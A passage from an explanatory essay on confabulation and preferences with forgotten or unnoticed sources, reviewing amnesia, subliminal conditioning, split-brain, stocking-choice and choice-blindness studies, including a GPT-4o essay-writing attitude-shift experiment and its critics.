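The payment experiment is better evidence than the print experiment that a forgotten choice can change what someone likes, but it tested only 23 healthy people. The researchers also write that the shift did not change over the week, but the statistic they print beside that statement is highly significant, so the report contains a mistake. Repeating the experiment with amnesic patients would show whether the shift survives when people have certainly forgotten what they paid for.

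### Nobody asked why

None of these researchers report asking participants to explain their preferences. Lieberman and colleagues asked which prints the patients had chosen, but not why they liked them. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people can form preferences whose source they can't name, but not about how they would explain those preferences.

Asking these patients to explain the shift would have been difficult. Suppose a patient ranks a Monet fourth, chooses it, and then ranks it third. If the patient says they like the light on the water, that may correctly explain nearly all of their liking, since they already liked the print before they chose it. It leaves out only the small rise after the choice. To ask about that rise, the experimenter would have to say, "Why do you like it more than you did earlier?", and a patient who has forgotten the earlier ranking can't tell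 whether they do. The biography experiment by Johnson and colleagues suits the question better, because the patients had never seen either man before.

### A language model that could still see its essay

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar effect in OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers had it write an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin, then rate him on four seven-point scales. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. It rated Putin higher after a favourable essay than after a control essay on the normal distribution, and lower after a hostile one. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, because the researchers steered the model towards one essay or the other.

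In a second study, of 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. In some prompts, they told it that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they needed more of one kind. In others, they required one kind. The ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 4.2 standard deviations when they offered a choice and by 3.2 when they did not. People's attitudes also shift more after writing an essay they believe they chose to write. The researchers concluded that the model has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though they do not claim that it is conscious.

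The essay was still in the model's context when it produced the ratings. The researchers asked each of the four questions in a separate branch of the conversation, which hid the other ratings but not the essay. An amnesic patient would be in a comparable position only if they had a written record of the choice in front of them. Lehr and colleagues accept that an essay in the context could influence later answers by itself, but they argue that this can't explain why offering a choice made the effect larger. However, the two kinds of prompt were also worded differently, and that wording stayed in the context too.

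Critics responded in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that a favourable or hostile essay affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, and argued that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers even if the model has nothing like a self. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

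Whichever side is right about the effect of choice, the model still had access to the event that shifted its ratings. Opening a new conversation would not recreate the patients' situation either. The researchers had switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, so nothing from the essay would carry over to affect the ratings.

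## Likes and fears formed without the person's knowledge

The amnesic patients who chose between art prints knew at the time that they were choosing, even if they forgot it minutes later. People can also acquire a preference from something they never noticed. They then have nothing to forget, so experimenters can study this in people with normal memories. But it is hard to show that the participants didn't notice the cause.

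### Seeing a pattern and missing the link

In *Impaired Preference Conditioning after Anterior Temporal Lobe Resection in Humans*, Johnsrude, Owen and colleagues (2000) covertly paired three abstract patterns with different rates of reward. People came to prefer the patterns that had brought more reward, but this learning was impaired in those who had lost the front part of a temporal lobe to surgery. The result fits animal research suggesting that the amygdala is critical for this kind of learning. However, the front of the temporal lobe contains more than the amygdala, and Boswell learned to prefer a kind experimenter after losing both amygdalae.

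An abstract pattern has few features that a person can cite to explain why she likes it. If an experiment has paired the pattern with a reward, a participant asked why she likes it could mention its balance or something it reminds her of, or say that she doesn't know. If she praises its balance and didn't notice the link with the reward, she has probably invented the reason.

"Missed" is ambiguous here. She might never have noticed that one pattern brought more rewards, in which case she could not have known the cause. Or she might have noticed this but not thought of it as a reason for liking the pattern.

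Psychologists disagree about how to tell a preference formed without awareness from one whose source was noticed and then forgotten. In a widely used procedure called the surveillance task, people do a distracting job while neutral items appear alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. If people who cannot report the pairings still prefer the items that appeared with pleasant ones, researchers infer that the liking formed without awareness. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a replication of this task by several laboratories. The dispute is largely over who should count as unaware, since a participant who fails to report a pairing may never have noticed it, may have noticed it and forgotten, or may have thought it too trivial to mention.

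### Symbols hidden between masks

An experimenter can avoid some of this trouble by hiding the symbol itself. In *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*, Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai (2014) showed people Japanese characters for 50 milliseconds each, with a jumble of overlapping characters for 67 milliseconds just before and just after each one. This is called masking, and people usually report seeing only the jumble.

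After each hidden character, the participant could press a key or do nothing. Pressing earned one shekel if the character was a "winning" one and cost one shekel if it was a "losing" one. Doing nothing had no effect on the money. Pine and colleagues told people to rely on their gut feeling. Each person completed 80 learning trials with one winning and one losing character, then another 80 with a second pair.

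People responded correctly on 51.4% of the learning trials, when guessing would give 50%. The effect is tiny but statistically significant, and accuracy rose to 52.8% in later trials without feedback. The next day, Pine and colleagues tried to undo the learning by making every press equally likely to win or lose, whichever character came before it.

On the third day, participants saw the characters in plain view for the first time, along with two new ones, and chose the one they preferred from each possible pair. The 21 people in the control group picked winning characters over losing ones about twice as often as the reverse. This preference seems to have been mostly dislike of the losing characters. People chose new characters over losing ones significantly more often than chance, but did not significantly prefer winning characters to new ones.

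The evidence for the preference is weaker than "twice as often" suggests. The published statistic corresponds to 55 of 84 choices, and the test treats those choices as independent. But each person made four of them, using the same four characters, so someone who happened to dislike the shape of one losing character would have rejected it twice. Another analysis, which treated each person as one unit and included the choices involving new characters, also found a difference, but it only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

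The other 19 participants showed no preference for winning over losing characters. They had done the same training, but on the second day they had a short reminder ten minutes before the experimenters changed the rules. Pine and colleagues suggest that the reminder made the memory briefly open to change, a process called reconsolidation. They acknowledge that to establish this, they would have needed a group who received the reminder at another time, which they did not have.

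Pine and colleagues don't report asking anyone why they preferred a character. Their design would have suited that question because the characters that won and lost were chosen at random for each person, much as an experimenter might swap the photographs in the biography experiment.

### Whether people saw more than they could say

Pine and colleagues checked for awareness in several ways. At the end of the first day, they asked participants what they had seen, and nobody correctly described what distinguished the characters. Before and after the training, participants also saw pairs of masked characters and said whether they were the same or different. Nobody did better than chance before the training, but two people did afterwards, and the researchers excluded them. On the third day, participants saw characters in plain view and said which ones had appeared earlier. The control group said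 yes to 48 of 84 old characters and 47 of 84 new ones.

These tests could miss weak awareness. In the same-or-different test, a person had to get at least 37 of 60 trials right to do significantly better than guessing. Someone whose true accuracy was 55% would fall short about four times in five and be counted as unaware. The characters in this test were also different from the ones linked to winning and losing money, and participants had no financial reason to try hard. Pine and colleagues accept that another kind of test might have been more sensitive.

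The researchers reply that anyone who had become aware of the characters would have performed dramatically better than chance. That would be true of someone who saw them clearly throughout. But a participant who knew which character won and which lost, glimpsed the character on three trials in every hundred, and guessed on the rest would respond correctly on 51.5% of trials, almost exactly the level that the participants reached. Occasional glimpses could therefore explain such a small amount of learning.

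Even if some participants were briefly aware of the characters on the first day, by the third day they could not tell them from new ones, so they could hardly have cited the earlier exposure as a reason for their preference. The preference would then have a forgotten source, like those of the amnesic patients, and would still be relevant to the question of invented reasons.

Later experiments raise the serious possibility that the learning did not happen at all, which would matter far more. Pine and colleagues adapted their method from *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008). That paper reported that people came to choose masked symbols that brought money over masked symbols that cost them money. Instrumental conditioning is learning what to do from the rewards and punishments that follow. Mastropasqua and Turatto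 (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found such learning, but only when people were attending to the place where the symbol appeared.

Other researchers found no such learning without awareness. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* reports the same failure to learn, along with heart measurements. People's hearts slowed after a wrong choice but not a right one when they could see the symbols, and responded no differently to winning and losing when they couldn't.

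Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, ran a registered replication of the 2008 experiment, committing to a plan before they collected the data. A public atlas of replications, in its entry for FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists the outcome as a failure and quotes the researchers as finding "evidence for absence of unconscious learning". That is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of learning, which could happen just because a study was too small.

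Pine's finding about preferences might still hold. By the third day his participants' key presses had fallen back to chance while the control group's preferences remained, so the two may depend on different associations, as Pine and colleagues argue. People may be able to pick up a faint dislike of a hidden symbol without learning what to do about it. But the effect on the first day was small, and a replication of the method behind it failed, so the lasting preference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

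### Fear without a picture

Cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres, creates a much stronger barrier to knowledge than any mask. Surgeons have done this to treat severe epilepsy. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the effect on vision. Each hemisphere receives information from the opposite side of the visual field, and after the operation it no longer passes that information to the other hemisphere. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

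If an experimenter flashes a picture to a split-brain patient's left, it reaches only the right hemisphere. The patient says that he saw nothing, but he can easily point to a similar object with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. The separation between the hemispheres can affect skills as well as sight. *Inner Workings* (Shen, 2014) describes a patient, W.J., who in 1962 could arrange painted blocks to match a pattern with his left hand but not with his right.

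As the case is usually told, Gazzaniga showed a split-brain patient known as V.P. a frightening film in the half of her visual field that led to her right hemisphere. She felt afraid but could not say what she had seen, and she blamed her fear on the room or the experimenter.

Her answer comes closer to meeting the four-part test than almost anything the amnesic patients said. Gazzaniga knew what had frightened her because he had shown her the film. V.P. could not report that cause and gave wrong ones instead. In blaming the experimenter, she also turned a passing fear into something like a dislike of a person. But she named two possible causes, so her answer sounds more like a guess than HW's flat statement that the beds were there because of an epidemic. Her explanation may also have been partly true, since a frightened person may find a laboratory, or the man running it, more threatening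 than before. Showing her a calm film in the same half of her visual field would help to separate these possibilities. If she felt at ease in the same room with the same man, neither could fully explain her fear.

Two routes could explain why V.P. could report her fear but not what was in the film. The fear may have crossed between the hemispheres through the smaller connections, which surgeons usually leave intact. Gazzaniga describes experiments in which the two halves still shared some control of attention. The fear may also have reached both halves through its effects on the body, since both can sense a racing heart.

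Amusement can apparently cross between the hemispheres in the same way. According to Scientific American's *Of Two Minds, One Consciousness*, Gazzaniga gave a patient's right hemisphere a stimulus to laugh and then asked why the patient was laughing. The patient replied, "You guys are so funny!" This patient sounds more certain than V.P., perhaps because people often do laugh at something others in the room have said or done.

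### The chicken and the shovel

Gazzaniga's best-known evidence concerns a choice. He and Joseph LeDoux showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to his right hemisphere, then asked him to pick matching pictures from a set. His right hand chose a chicken to match the foot, and his left hand chose a shovel to match the snow. When the researchers asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

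Only the right hemisphere had received the picture of the snowstorm, so the speaking left hemisphere had no information on why the hand had moved. But the patient could see the shovel and the chicken, and he combined them into a sensible reason. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere has a mechanism he calls the interpreter, which constantly looks for explanations of events, including the person's own actions. In an interview for BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*, he says it makes everything a person does seem part of one story. He thinks it evolved because someone who asks why an event happened can cope better if it happens again.

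Another experiment supports the theory without relying entirely on what people say. In a guessing game, a light appeared at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. A player who always guesses "top" is right 80% of the time. People tend to look for a sequence instead, and they were right only 68% of the time, the score expected from guessing "top" on a random 80% of turns (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Gazzaniga reports that the right hemisphere of split-brain patients favoured the top, as rats do, while the left kept searching for a pattern and came up with a theory when asked to explain its guesses.

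### What the interpreter does not explain

Split-brain patients don't always invent a reason for what they did. In a filmed experiment transcribed in Multimedia-English's *Split brain behavioral experiment*, a patient named Joe says he saw a hammer, then draws a saw with his left hand. Asked what he drew it for, he says, "I don't know." Textbooks make invented reasons sound automatic, and Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* states that a patient in this position doesn't reply "I don't know". In its example, a patient gets up after his right hemisphere receives the command "Walk", and when someone asks why, he says he is going to get a Coke.

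One such answer doesn't refute the theory, since a mechanism that looks for explanations could sometimes fail to find one. Joe also had less to work with than the man with the shovel, who had a chicken in front of him to use in a story. But the theory needs to predict when a patient will invent a reason and when he will admit ignorance. If it allows either answer in any situation, neither answer counts as evidence for it. The proportion of trials on which patients say "I don't know" would be more informative than a collection of their best invented reasons.

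The method also favours the left hemisphere because, if only that half can speak, every spoken explanation will come from it, even if the right half has explanations of its own. The guessing game partly avoids this problem because players answer by pressing buttons. But looking for a sequence of lights is different from inventing a reason for one's own behaviour, and the two may have different mechanisms.

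The patient, like Swati with the stockings, might have taken "why?" as a request to say how the pictures went together, without claiming to know what had made him point. A shovel can be used to clean out a chicken shed. The researchers could have asked him how sure he was that he had been thinking of a chicken shed when he pointed.

Much of this research relies on about a dozen split-brain patients, according to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*. These patients also differ from one another. Gazzaniga writes that his first cases were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. The "Walk" example therefore depends on a patient whose right hemisphere could read. Another patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation, so experimenters could no longer assume that his explanations came from the left.

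Gazzaniga also describes how a patient's drawing misled him. He flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as though the two hemispheres had combined the words. When he tried "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky above a scraping tool rather than a skyscraper. Each hemisphere had been adding its own picture to the same sheet of paper. The first drawing was coherent even though nothing in the brain had combined the words, which is a reason to be careful about attributing every coherent explanation to a single interpreter.

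### Who failed to see the film

Researchers still disagree about what split-brain surgery does to consciousness, according to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) hold that each hemisphere has an independent stream of consciousness. An essay republished by Brewminate disputes this because split-brain patients feel and behave normally and say that they are unchanged. Marinsek and Gazzaniga accept that the patients walk, talk and joke like anyone else, but they take this to show that consciousness survives in both halves.

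The disagreement affects how we should describe V.P. If her right hemisphere was separately conscious, it consciously saw the frightening film, and only the hemisphere that answered the question did not have access to the source of her fear. Her ignorance would be unlike that of Pine's participants, who on his account never saw the characters at all. If she had a single consciousness, the film frightened her without her ever being aware of what it showed. Her spoken explanation would be equally wrong in both cases, but her fear would have formed without her knowledge only in the second.

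## Shoppers explaining a choice between identical stockings

People with intact brains can also give wrong reasons for a choice, even with everything relevant in front of them. The best-known evidence comes from a study in which shoppers chose from a row of identical stockings. Bortolotti's three imaginary shoppers are based on this study.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by, as if for a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality and why. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. The paper does not report the share for each position. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and they also favoured the right. The researchers found this by accident while trying to influence people's choices by changing the smell of the garments, which made no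 difference.

No shopper mentioned position as a reason. They cited features of the stockings, such as the knit, sheerness or weave. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman". Nisbett and Wilson accept that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. Embarrassment could also explain why nobody mentioned position unprompted, but only if every shopper who knew it had affected them kept quiet.

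In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him act rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His warmth or coldness had affected how students judged these traits, but those who saw the cold version insisted that the traits had made them dislike him.

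A student who says "I can't stand his accent" may find the accent irritating because they dislike the man, but think they dislike him because of the accent. If the Korsakoff patients did say that the good man had a nicer face, they may have made the same mistake.

### Shared beliefs about causes

Nisbett and Wilson explain these errors by distinguishing what is in a person's mind from the process that put it there. People know private facts such as what they are feeling, attending to and intending to do, but they don't observe the process that produces a feeling or a choice. Someone asked for his mother's maiden name answers at once, but if asked how he came up with it, he can only say that it came to him. Nisbett and Wilson think the processes behind liking and choosing are equally hidden, and that people fail to notice this because they can answer "why?" fluently.

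On this theory, people explain their reactions using beliefs about what usually causes such reactions. They learn many of these beliefs from their culture, either as explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed") or as looser expectations, such as that flowers please the person who receives them. Other beliefs come from experience, or from a resemblance between a possible cause and its effect. People judge how plausible each possible cause is and report one that seems likely. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found an obvious answer, and checked only that his worst enemies hadn't been there.

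A person can therefore give the right reason without any insight into the process. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. According to the theory, people should be right when the true cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when few other causes seem plausible. The sheerness of stockings is a very plausible reason for liking them, while their position on a table is an implausible one. The theory is more specific than Gazzaniga's idea of an interpreter because it predicts which explanations will be wrong.

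### Asking people who were not there

If participants rely on shared beliefs, people who have only heard the situation described should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a participant's explanation as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the ones these outside observers give.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used the test in an experiment in which women read a long file on a woman applying to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, answered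 general questions, such as how much a person's good looks would affect their liking for her.

The researchers worked out the real effect of each factor by comparing readers whose file included it with readers whose file did not. They then calculated correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' answers | Readers' reports compared with real effects |
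|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, as the theory predicts, since everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem clever. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their answers and the real effects. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports bore little relation to what had influenced them but still agreed closely with the observers' answers.

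These correlations are less reliable than they look because each compares averages for only five factors. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual significance test, so 0.84 and 0.77 would both fail. The low correlations are also imprecise, and five points are too few to support Nisbett and Wilson's description of the readers' accuracy on those three judgements as "literally nil".

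Averaging can also hide what individuals know. Suppose half of the readers liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee, half liked her less, and each reader knew which way the spill had affected her own opinion. The average effect would be about zero, and so would the average reported effect. Observers who guessed that spilling coffee makes no difference would seem as accurate as the readers, even though they didn't know how the spill had affected any individual reader.

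Participants' explanations also matched outsiders' predictions in an experiment on factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the extract's impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

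### Whether the shoppers could have known

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published a reply in 1978. According to its PhilArchive summary, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their argument in a way that no evidence could refute. They also reanalysed the job application experiment and reported clear evidence that the readers had access to the causes of their judgements.

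The complaint that the theory can't be refuted has some force, since no explanation could count against it if wrong ones are taken to show a lack of insight and correct ones are put down to lucky beliefs. The observer test seems to solve this because participants might do better than observers. But Nisbett and Wilson attribute any such advantage to participants' knowledge of private facts, such as how they have reacted to similar things before, and don't count that knowledge as access to the process.

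Smith and Miller also objected that the experiments required individuals to report a cause that is visible only across a group. An experimenter finds the effect of position by comparing dozens of choices, but each shopper makes only one. The difficulty is clearest in an experiment where Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words. They expected one pair, "ocean–moon", to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

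Of every 20 students who gave a target answer after learning the pair, about 10 would have given it anyway. Those 10 may have been right to cite their mothers. The other 10 left out the word pair, which made the difference, though they may have needed both the pair and a mother who used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right to name another factor as more important. As with any planted cause, the result is better evidence about the group than about any one student.

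Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop another of Smith and Miller's arguments, that position affected the shoppers only through a rule they were following. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up choosing the one on the right. She has chosen by comparing quality, so she is right to cite quality and to deny that position influenced her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, a choice nobody would say was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

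A looser version of the rule fits the results better, since the strict version predicts that everyone would choose the right-hand pair, and some people chose the left-hand one. Suppose each shopper keeps a favourite, compares it with the next pair, and is equally likely to choose either, because they are identical. The last pair then wins half the time. The first pair has to survive three comparisons, which happens one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). The last pair therefore beats the first by four to one, very close to the ratio that Nisbett and Wilson found, though no shopper in this example cares about position. So the ratio can't establish that position influenced anyone directly. The example doesn't show how the shoppers actually chose, since other habits could produce the same ratio.

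If the shoppers did follow such a rule, it is odd that they didn't mention it. A shopper could easily have said that the pairs all seemed alike and she had gone with the last one. Newell and Shanks reply that nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in order, and that only a denial would have established an unconscious influence. The study also can't show whether the chosen pair looked sheerer to a shopper when she chose it, as it would have to Sylvia, or whether she thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked.

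Using identical stockings may also have made people look worse at explaining themselves than they usually are. A shopper who has to pick the best of four identical pairs can't have a good reason based on quality, so almost any reason she gives will be wrong about the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. We therefore can't estimate from their results how often people are wrong in ordinary life, where one pair may be better than another.

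Newell and Shanks also cite three studies from the 1980s in which participants identified what had influenced them better than observers did. They conclude that it is far too strong to say that participants know no more than outsiders. Nisbett (2006) still held his view. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a short essay that reuses the old title, he wrote that social psychology's most important discovery in 50 years was that people are unreliable about why they liked or did something.

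The dispute is partly about how much to conclude from poor evidence. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) shared their doubts about an intelligent unconscious that makes decisions for us, but warned against concluding that there are no unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) thought the review understated the evidence.

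*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair without knowing what caused her choice. The paper also argues that sceptics wrongly treat introspection as reasoning or as looking back on a decision. On this view, the shoppers' mistakes do not settle whether they could observe themselves deciding at the time. But people who are asked why they like something have usually already decided, and the question is often about the cause.

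### Reasons that change the preference

Giving a reason for a preference may also change the preference. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed their reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. Disagreeing with an expert about jam is not necessarily a mistake, so *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) measured how satisfied people were with their own choices.

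Researchers showed 43 women students a Monet poster, a Van Gogh poster and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Afterwards, each woman rated the posters and chose one to take home while nobody was watching. Of the 21 who had written about their studies, 20 took an art poster, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had written reasons.

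About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Those who had written reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.26 for the others. Both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the appeal of a cat with a caption is easier to put into words than that of a Monet. The women who wrote reasons gave about two for liking each humorous poster and only one for disliking it, although the group who wrote no reasons didn't much care for those posters. The researchers think these women adopted the opinion their reasons implied, then returned to their usual taste once the reasons had faded.

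Changed choices may not explain all of the dissatisfaction. Women who wrote reasons and still took an art poster should have been content, since they had made the usual choice. Yet their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women who took an art poster without writing reasons. This difference may be due to chance or to which women chose which poster. The experiment gives stronger evidence that writing reasons changed what people chose than it gives about why they later regretted it.

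A reason that had nothing to do with a person's first reaction can apparently become a cause of what she does next. A woman who took the cat poster because she had just praised its caption in writing would be telling the truth if she later said she took it for the caption. To show that a reason is invented, an experimenter therefore has to ask what caused the preference at a particular time. Researchers who ask an amnesic patient to explain a liking in session after session might also change the liking they are trying to measure.

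### A patient with less to go on

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become less accurate with time. A person may forget what influenced her, or imagine something that was never there, and her explanation should then become more stereotyped. An amnesic patient can forget the influence within minutes.

Healthy people can even forget that their opinions have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their views on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject with another student, who secretly worked for the experimenters and had prepared persuasive arguments against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they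 would check the answers. On average, the former supporters recalled that they had been against busing all along.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory holds that the shoppers inferred the causes of their choices. An amnesic patient who explains a liking has to do the same with less information. The man at the party could check that his enemies weren't there, but a patient who prefers one of two men she doesn't recognize can't check whether either has helped or hurt her. She has only their faces, their manner, her feeling, and general beliefs about why people like each other. The theory predicts that she will say something like "he has a kind face", and that outsiders who see the two photographs and learn which man she prefers will guess the same reason.

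The theory fits some of the patients' recorded remarks better than others. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be confident in an explanation when the candidates are few, obvious and plausible. H.M.'s remarks fit, since he could see nothing that would account for his unease and remained unsure. HW's don't, because most people would explain a building full of beds by saying it was a hospital, but he said there had been an epidemic. Shared beliefs therefore can't fully explain his answer.

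Claparède's patient raises a problem for the observer test. Someone told only that a woman wouldn't shake a doctor's hand would be very unlikely to guess that she was worried about hidden pins. Her answer was more accurate than an outsider's, so Nisbett and Wilson would have to count her as aware of the cause, although she didn't remember the pinprick. The test can show that a person has information that outsiders lack, but not that she got it by introspection or knows where it came from.

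Newell and Shanks give a more ordinary example of a forgotten source. A mother tells her daughter that spinach is rich in iron. Years later the daughter orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, unaware that the belief came from her mother's advice. Newell and Shanks say that it would be wrong to call this an unconscious influence, because she can justify the order by what she now believes. A patient who says "I just like him better" is in a similar position, since she correctly reports the feeling behind her choice and omits only its source. But the daughter still remembers that spinach contains iron and can give that as her reason for thinking it healthy. The patient has forgotten the facts that justified her feeling, so if someone asks why she likes the man, she has to find a new reason or say that she doesn't know.

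## People defending a choice they did not make

The stocking study can't show that any particular shopper gave a wrong reason. That would require a reason that could not have produced the person's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to obtain such reasons in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used hidden duplicate cards to hand over the rejected face instead.

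Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces and gave reasons for six of their choices, three of them swapped. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some five, and some as long as they liked. The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, leaving 354 swapped trials. Participants showed signs of noticing only 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and two dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%.

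Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions. They described such an experiment to participants who had voiced no suspicion and asked whether they would notice a swap. Of those who had missed all three swaps, 84% said they would. The researchers then revealed the trick and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped faces. Counting every kind of detection, including by people who also picked out some wrong faces, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

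### Praising dark hair after choosing a blonde

One participant chose a blonde woman, was given the photograph of a dark-haired one, and said they had chosen her because she had dark hair, which can't have been the reason for their original choice. Most reasons are less revealing, because a reason like "She has a nice face" could be true of both women and might be a real memory of the first. The researchers therefore counted a reason as certainly invented only if all their raters agreed that it cited a feature unique to the wrong face. Some participants made the opposite mistake. One praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so they must have been describing the face they had originally chosen.

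Nobody knows why the participant originally preferred the blonde woman. The example therefore meets the last part of the four-part test, that the stated reason is not the cause, but not the first, that someone knows the cause. Because the method doesn't require knowing the cause, researchers have also adapted it for language models by showing a model words it did not choose.

Johansson and colleagues expected people to sound less sure of themselves when they explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which reasons followed a swap found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

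Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences in the reasons given by 80 new participants. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of undetected swaps, counting pauses, hedges such as "I suppose", laughter, pronouns and many other features. Two of the 47 comparisons were statistically significant. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Chance alone would produce about two such results, and neither difference appeared in the reasons from the first experiment. The same methods could detect differences in how people talk, since they found more than twenty between men and women.

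The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish that people usually invent their reasons even for choices they really made, a possibility the researchers had raised. A true reason and an invented one can have the same wording, as with Bortolotti's three shoppers, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the reasons people gave for their real choices were true.

Brain scans give some support to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves using shared beliefs about causes. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that people explaining swapped choices used brain regions that also help them understand other people. But a region can be involved in more than one kind of thinking, so its activity is only indirect evidence of how someone arrived at a reason.

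### Jam, tea and politics

People might keep better track of familiar choices than of choices between strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas. The shoppers chose a favourite, then sampled it again while explaining what they liked about it. The researchers had secretly switched the contents, but shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Many missed even a switch between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

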